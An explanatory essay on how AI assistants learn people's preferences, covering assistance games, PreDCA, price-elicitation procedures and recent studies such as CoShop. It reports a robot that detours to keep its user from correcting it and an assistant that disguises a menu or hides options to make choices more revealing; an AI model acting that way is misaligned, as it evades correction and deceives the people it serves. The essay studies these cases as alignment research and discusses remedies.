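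If answering bothers the person as much as losing $2 would, the assistant shouldn't ask for the sake of one purchase. But if the person might want the same item every month, two months are enough to justify the question.

### Asking only when it pays

In ordinary reward learning, the assistant first learns a reward function and then pursues it. In an assistance game, a single plan covers both learning and acting, and the assistant can ask the person questions at any point. Rohin Shah and colleagues compared the two designs in *Benefits of assistance over reward learning* (2020).

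A made-up example shows why the difference matters. An assistant goes out to buy a person's usual wine, and there is a 20% chance that the shop has run out. The shop also sells two substitutes, and the person is equally likely to prefer either. Getting the wrong one is as bad for them as losing $4, and answering a question is as bad as losing 50 cents. An assistant that must finish learning before it sets out does better not to ask, since asking always costs 50 cents and guessing costs 0.2 × 0.5 × $4 = 40 cents on average. An assistant that can call from the shop asks only when the usual wine has run out, which costs 10 cents on average. It doesn't need a programmed rule about when to ask, because it already counts the person's trouble and disappointment in the same total.

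Neural networks can find such strategies by trial and error. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), researchers trained a principal and an assistant together on a grid, where both earned a point for each object of the right kind and lost a point for any other. By the end of training, the assistant's actions earned nearly all the reward. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues note in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2025) that these networks invented ways to seek information and answer questions.

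### An assistant that avoids the answer

An assistant that is uncertain about what a person wants won't necessarily try to learn more. In a post on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, Paul Christiano described a robot that has to deliver an item and thinks there is a 60% chance that the user wants it at home and a 40% chance at the office. Delivering it to the right place scores 1, and to the wrong place 0. The robot always pursues the reward function that currently seems most likely, so it sets off for the user's home. One route passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and the user would speak up if the robot were going the wrong way.

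The robot scores both routes with its current reward function, which rewards only delivery to the home. If it passes the restaurant, there is a 40% chance that the user will send it to the office, so its expected score is 0.6. If it avoids the restaurant, its expected score is 1. The robot will therefore take a detour that lowers its score by up to 0.4 to keep the user from correcting it. A robot that valued the information properly would take a detour of the same size to pass the restaurant, because doing so guarantees the right delivery.

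Averaging over the two reward functions doesn't solve the problem if the weights stay fixed. A robot that gives home a weight of 0.6 and the office 0.4 has an expected reward of 0.6 if it avoids the user. If it passes the restaurant, its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. This calculation leaves out the fact that the user will send the robot to the office only when the office is the right place.

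Christiano offered two remedies. The robot could learn the user's preferences about how it behaves, since the user predictably doesn't want it to dodge them. Or its designers could define its goal once and for all as the user's expected utility given everything the robot will ever observe, including future answers. Christiano found the second remedy more attractive but harder to apply when the robot can't compute the probabilities involved. The second remedy also requires that the robot can't influence the answers, a condition Armstrong and colleagues called uninfluenceability.

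### Records from before the help began

The easiest evidence to get may already exist. If the person bought wine for years before they had an assistant, each purchase shows what they would choose at full price. The assistant doesn't have to estimate an expected subsidy, and the person gives up only some privacy.

The assistant can also learn about a person's preferences from their surroundings. In *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah considers a robot that enters an environment where someone has been acting for some time. Because that person has already arranged things to suit themselves, the robot can infer a good deal from the arrangement. Shah shows that this is especially useful for learning what the robot should leave alone, which people often forget to mention.

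But a robot that relied only on this evidence would have what Shah calls a "status quo bias". It would strongly prefer the world as it found it and change very little, so it has to combine this evidence with other sources. It also needs to know how the scene came about. For example, a rack of dusty bottles may hold the wines a person likes least, because the person drank the others.

Old records can also mislead because the person's tastes and income may have changed, and the shop may now sell wines they have never tried. The person may even have known that help was coming. Someone who expects an assistant in January has a reason to put off buying expensive wine in December, so even the last purchases before the help began may not be unaided choices.

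### Goals from before the assistant existed

Alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a theoretical design for an AI system that takes the idea of prior records to its limit. The system looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. It selects those that are causally close to its starting point and about as capable as a human, infers what they wanted at that time, and pursues those goals.

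To infer the goals, the system gives each candidate utility function U a weight proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / (share of random policies that do at least as well by U as the agent did),

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. The formula favours functions that are simple and that the agent served unusually well.

For example, suppose someone made ten purchases, each from a choice of four bottles, and took the cheapest red every time. There are 4^10, or about a million, possible lists of purchases, and only this one scores as high under the function "prefers the cheapest red". If that function takes 8 bits to describe, its weight is 2^(−8) × 2^20 = 4,096. A function that rewards exactly this list fits just as well but takes about 20 bits to describe, so its weight is about 1. The reversed function, "avoids the cheapest red", has a weight far below 1 because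 every other list scores at least as high under it.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that simplicity alone can't rule out the reversed function. Kosoy's formula can because it also assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want. The inference is sensitive to the person's mistakes. If the person had taken the cheapest red only eight times out of ten, the weight of the function that favors the cheapest red would drop from 4,096 to about 9. More purchases would raise it again.

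The goals are those the person had before the system existed, so the system gains nothing by changing what the person wants now. It also ignores any goals the person has developed since. Commenters on the proposal have asked how the system could reconstruct the past if someone had erased or faked the evidence. One reply was that a sufficiently capable system would find other traces, though nobody has shown how many would survive. The system would also have to estimate K(U), since no program can compute it exactly for every function.

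The prospect of an assistant's help can change people's choices before the assistant exists. The people who build it generally expect it to work, so they may already be leaving furniture for it to assemble. To interpret what they did, PreDCA would have to model what they expected from the system they were building.

### Pauses and advice

An assistant that is already helping can stop for a while to see what the person does alone, but the person loses the help during the pause. If the assistant doesn't warn them, they will choose as though it were still going to help, and the choice will be no more informative than before. If it warns them, they may put off the choice until the pause ends.

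Suppose a bottle costs $30 and is worth $40 to the person this week or $36 next week. Without help, they would buy it now, for a gain of $10 instead of $6. But if the assistant has paused its help and they know it will pay half from next week, waiting gains them $21, so they don't buy this week. An observer who ignored next week's help would conclude that the bottle was worth less than $30 to them. A longer pause makes waiting less attractive but costs the person more. Even then, their choices during the pause show what they want after months of help, which may differ from what they would have wanted without it.

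The assistant can also give advice and leave the person to act and pay the full price, so that it doesn't have to correct for a subsidy. The person then chooses with better information than they would have had alone, which helps if the assistant wants to know what they value but is a drawback if it wants to predict what they would choose unaided.

But some people just follow advice. Suppose the person is equally likely to prefer either of two bottles. Half the time they take the recommended one without thinking, and otherwise they take the one they prefer. When they accept a recommendation, the probability that they prefer that bottle rises only from 1/2 to 2/3. When they reject it, the assistant can be sure they prefer the other. The assistant can learn more from the person's choice by listing the options without recommending any, though the person then has to do more work.

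### Random co-payments

If the assistant doesn't know what subsidy the person expects, it can announce one. Before each trip to the shop, it could draw a share at random and promise to pay that share of the bill. Suppose the shop offers a $60 bottle and a $15 bottle, and the person takes the cheap one when the assistant pays a quarter and the expensive one when it pays half. The expensive bottle costs the person $33.75 more in the first case and $22.50 more in the second, so its extra value to them lies between those two figures. Because the draw is random, as in the bed-net experiment, a change in their choices must come from the subsidy or from chance.

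On some trips the person gets less help only so that the assistant can learn. The person may also put off buying until a better draw, so each draw should apply long enough that waiting isn't worthwhile. The method works only over the range of terms the assistant is willing to set. For example, an assistant that never lets the person pay more than $10 can't find out whether they would have paid $45.

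The researchers in Zambia preserved the information in a household's choice while still helping, by announcing a discount only after the household had agreed to a price. If an assistant did this regularly, the person would gradually come to expect it. If it paid in full for one purchase in ten, chosen at random, the person would learn to expect an average subsidy of 10%. An observer who ignored this would overestimate the strength of the person's preference by about 11%, which is easy to correct if the person's expectation matches the actual rate.

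### Asking for a price

An accepted or rejected offer gives the assistant a single inequality. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964, gives it a number. (This is a different Becker from the economist who wrote about rotten kids.) It works as follows:

1. The person states the highest price b that they would pay for the item.
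2. A random device draws a price p, which doesn't depend on b.
3. If p is no higher than b, the person buys the item and pays p. If p is higher, they don't buy it.

The person does best to state their true value, because b decides only whether they buy and has no effect on the price they pay. Suppose the item is worth $12 to them. If they state $16 and the price comes out at $14, they have to buy at a loss of $2. If they state $8 and the price comes out at $10, they miss a gain of $2. When the price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20, their expected gain is

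(vb − b²/2) / 20,

which is highest when b equals v. Stating $12 gains them $3.60 on average, and stating $8 or $16 gains them $3.20.

However, a person who misstates the value by $1 in this example loses only 2.5 cents on average, which may be too little to make them think hard about the answer. Many people also find the procedure confusing and treat it like haggling, in which naming a low price helps. And someone who can buy the same bottle down the road for $10 has no reason to state more than $10, even if it is worth $12 to them.

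The assistant also has to make clear who pays the drawn price, p. A person who expects the assistant to cover half will state twice what the item is worth to them, because they would pay only half of p. The assistant therefore still needs to know what subsidy the person expects, but the procedure gives it a natural moment to settle this.

### When answers set future help

All of this assumes that nothing else depends on the answer. But an assistant usually asks because it plans to use the answer later, and the person may know this.

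Suppose the assistant runs the procedure today for someone who values the bottle at $12. It has also announced that next month it will supply another bottle and charge them half of whatever price they state now. If they state $12, they expect to gain $3.60 today and $6 next month, for a total of $9.60. If they state $2, they expect to gain only $1.10 today but $11 next month, for a total of $12.10, which is the most they can expect from any answer. The promise of one future bottle therefore lowers the price they state from $12 to $2, because answering honestly would gain them only $2.50 more today.

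Other rules push the answer up. If the assistant will give a free bottle next month to anyone who states at least $10, a person who values the bottle at $6 will state $10. The exaggeration costs them 40 cents on average today and gets them a bottle they value at $6. The same circularity arises when an assistant bases its payments on choices that the payments have influenced.

The assistant can avoid the problem by setting a budget before it asks, as with the $60 given in advance in the wine shop, and using the answers only to decide what to buy. The person then does best by answering truthfully if they keep the change and believe that today's answer won't affect next month's budget.

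### Unfamiliar choices and gambles

Some utility functions fit everything the person has done so far but predict different responses to something they have never been offered. In an earlier example, years of shopping trips couldn't show whether the person disliked or enjoyed the walk to the wine shop. The assistant can find out with one offer of free delivery, which the person will accept only if they dislike the walk. Similarly, it can learn whether someone prefers good bottles to corked ones by pointing out which is which and letting them choose.

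The assistant can learn how strong a preference is even when it pays for everything, by making the person give up something other than the price. It could offer a choice between the expensive bottle and the cheap bottle plus $30 in cash. Someone who takes the expensive bottle has shown that the difference between the bottles is worth at least $30 to them. The assistant can also use lotteries between bottles, like the earlier lottery between holidays.

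But people often violate that method's assumption that they value a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) includes a standard test of this. A participant chooses between a prize M for certain and an 80% chance of a larger prize H, then between a 25% chance of M and a 20% chance of H. The second pair divides both probabilities by four, so anyone who values lotteries at their average utility should choose M both times or H both times. Many people choose M in the first pair and H in the second.

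Ellis and Huang gave 267 people four chances to show this kind of reversal or a related one, in either direction, and 75% showed at least one. Some of the reversals may have been ordinary mistakes. Still, an assistant measuring someone's utility could get quite different numbers depending on which kind of lottery it used. Unfamiliar choices are also harder for the person, who may not yet know what they think of the options.

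### Choosing or telling

Ellis and Huang mainly asked whether an AI agent learns more from people's choices or from their written instructions. Participants first chose between two lotteries 13 times. Then, with those choices in front of them, they wrote a prompt describing how they liked to choose. The researchers gave the choices to one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 and the prompt to another. Each copy predicted what the participant would choose in 13 new, similar problems.

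The first 13 choices could affect a participant's bonus only through what the AI agent learned from them, so participants' only reason to make them was to inform the agent. The new choices could pay out directly, and Ellis and Huang didn't tell participants that these would serve as the test.

| What the AI agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
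| Two choices from easy problems | 68% |
| The participant's prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The gap of three percentage points between choices and prompts is statistically significant but is less than half a question in 13. Compared with an agent given no information about the participant, though, the choices improved predictions by nine points and the prompts by six. Two choices worked as well as the prompt if they came from the harder problems or from the pairs that test for reversals. A standard economic model fitted to the same 13 choices did about as well as the AI agent, at 75%.

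The success of Claude's prompts suggests that words can convey nearly as much as choices, but that people struggle to find the right words. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, and the participants' averaged 239. Participants whose choices showed more reversals were harder to predict from either their choices or their prompts, and the drop in accuracy was larger for prompts. Preferences that don't fit a simple rule may be especially hard to write down.

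Letting each person pick how to inform the assistant doesn't solve this. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and prompts for 28%, with the rest tied. When Ellis and Huang asked participants which source the agent should use, 56% of those who weren't tied picked the better one, which is not significantly better than chance. Participants mostly picked the source they believed was better, but their beliefs were often wrong.

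The test favours choices in one respect, because the new problems closely resembled the old ones. Thirteen choices between lotteries give an assistant no information about what a person wants in a wine, while a sentence such as "I never want to spend more than $20 on a bottle" applies in every shop. When choices and statements conflict, the assistant has to decide which to believe. Claude followed the prompt in 67% of conflicts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49%.

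### Questions a person can't answer yet

People can't reliably answer even a clear question if it asks for too fine a distinction. Suppose an assistant knows that the difference between two bottles is worth $45 to $60 to someone. To halve the range, it might ask whether the difference is worth more than $52.50. But if the true figure is $55 and the person is noisy-rational with β at 0.1 per dollar, they will say "yes" only 56% of the time.

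Other questions fail because the person has no preference to report. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, give the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread. Asking which depth they prefer is useless until they know why it matters. Saracay and colleagues borrow a classification from economics. People can state a preference about some features, such as price, as soon as someone asks. For other features they need to see examples first, and for the most technical ones they need an explanation.

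In a test of these ideas, 25 people imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, they could state a preference, ask for examples, or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

The researchers then built CoShop, a benchmark in which an AI agent recommends items to simulated shoppers. Each shopper is based on a real customer's history of buying clothes or rating films or books, and has a target item that the customer bought or rated highly. At first the shopper is aware of only a few of their preferences. The agent can talk with the shopper for up to five turns. It searches the catalogue and recommends five items, and the shopper picks one using only the preferences they have formed by then. The agent succeeds if the shopper picks the target.

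Saracay and colleagues tested five language models, none of which succeeded more than 56% of the time in any of the three categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received the full list of preferences at the start, but shoppers ended up with their target only 27.6% of the time when it had to learn their preferences through conversation. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time with shoppers who could answer any question about their preferences and 27.7% of the time with those who needed examples or explanations for some features.

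The agents asked many questions but rarely explained anything. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions were requests to confirm something the shopper had already said. The agents showed example items, but often described them only by features the shopper already knew about. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

When the researchers gave two language models the shopper's earlier purchases or ratings, both did worse in all three categories, with GPT-4.1 mini falling from 36% to 24% on average. The shopper had made those choices unaided, which should make them the most informative kind, so an assistant needs to know how to use good records as well as have them. A customer's earlier jumpers may also do little to help predict which one they will choose next.

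An assistant's explanation might shape a person's preference as well as reveal it. CoShop can't test for this because its simulated shoppers have fixed targets, which explanations can reveal but not change. In the sweater study, the researchers counted an explanation as successful if participants then wrote down any preference. A differently worded explanation might have led them to write a different one, and the assistant would then have learned partly about the effect of its own wording.

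### Hiding facts to make a choice more revealing

An assistant that controls what the person sees can also change the set of options the person chooses from. Emmons and colleagues define an action as interfering with observations if the assistant could have done something else that had the same effects on the world but gave the person more information. They prove that an assistant whose goals exactly match the person's may still have reason to interfere.

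In one of their examples, a person picks one of two computers for a job, and the assistant later picks a computer for a second job. Some computers specialise in graphics chips and others in ordinary processors, which may come from Intel or AMD. The person cares a lot about the kind of computer and a little about the brand of processor, but the assistant knows neither preference. Both kinds of computer are available for the second job. Getting the preferred option is worth 1 on the first job and 10 on the second.

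Suppose both computers available for the first job have ordinary processors, one from each brand. If the assistant shows the true menu, the person picks their preferred brand and gets 1. But the assistant learns nothing about graphics chips from this choice, so if both kinds are equally likely to be preferred, its guess on the second job is worth 5 on average, for an expected total of 6.

The assistant could instead make one of the computers look like a graphics machine. The person then chooses according to the preference that matters for the second job. They still get an ordinary processor, and because they couldn't compare brands, they get their preferred brand only half the time, which is worth 0.5 on average. But the assistant learns what it needs for the second job, which is worth the full 10. The table adds two other possibilities.

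| First job | Value of first job | Value of second job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True menu, and the person picks their favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Disguised menu | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True menu, and the person's pick is a code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True menu, and the person also states their preference | 1 | 10 | 11 |

In the third row, the person picks the first computer to mean "I prefer graphics chips" and the second to mean the opposite, regardless of brand. This code does as well as the disguise without hiding anything, but Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible because the person and the assistant would have had to agree on it beforehand.

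Letting the person state their preference gives the best total, because they can then choose the brand they like and tell the assistant about graphics chips separately. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that if the person and the assistant can send each other messages freely, in at least one best pair of strategies the person chooses what they like and the assistant hides nothing.

The proof assumes that sending a message doesn't lower the person's utility and that the recipient understands it. In the example, stating the preference still beats the disguise as long as doing so lowers the person's utility by less than 0.5. But if the assistant misunderstood the message one time in ten, the total would fall from 11 to 10, and the disguise would be better again. Since people struggle to put their preferences into words, letting them send messages to the assistant won't always remove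 this reason to interfere.

The calculation also leaves out what happens if the person finds out. Someone who learns that the menu is sometimes false may start choosing with that in mind, and the assistant would then need a model of their suspicions to interpret later choices. Emmons and colleagues suggest that designers could make such interference visible to users and let them turn it off.

An assistant may also hide options to steer the person towards a better choice. In another of the paper's examples, someone wants to install software that comes in ten versions, and only the assistant knows which will work on their computer. If the assistant can't tell them, its best move is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. The person then installs a version that works, but their choice gives no information about how they would have ranked the hidden versions.
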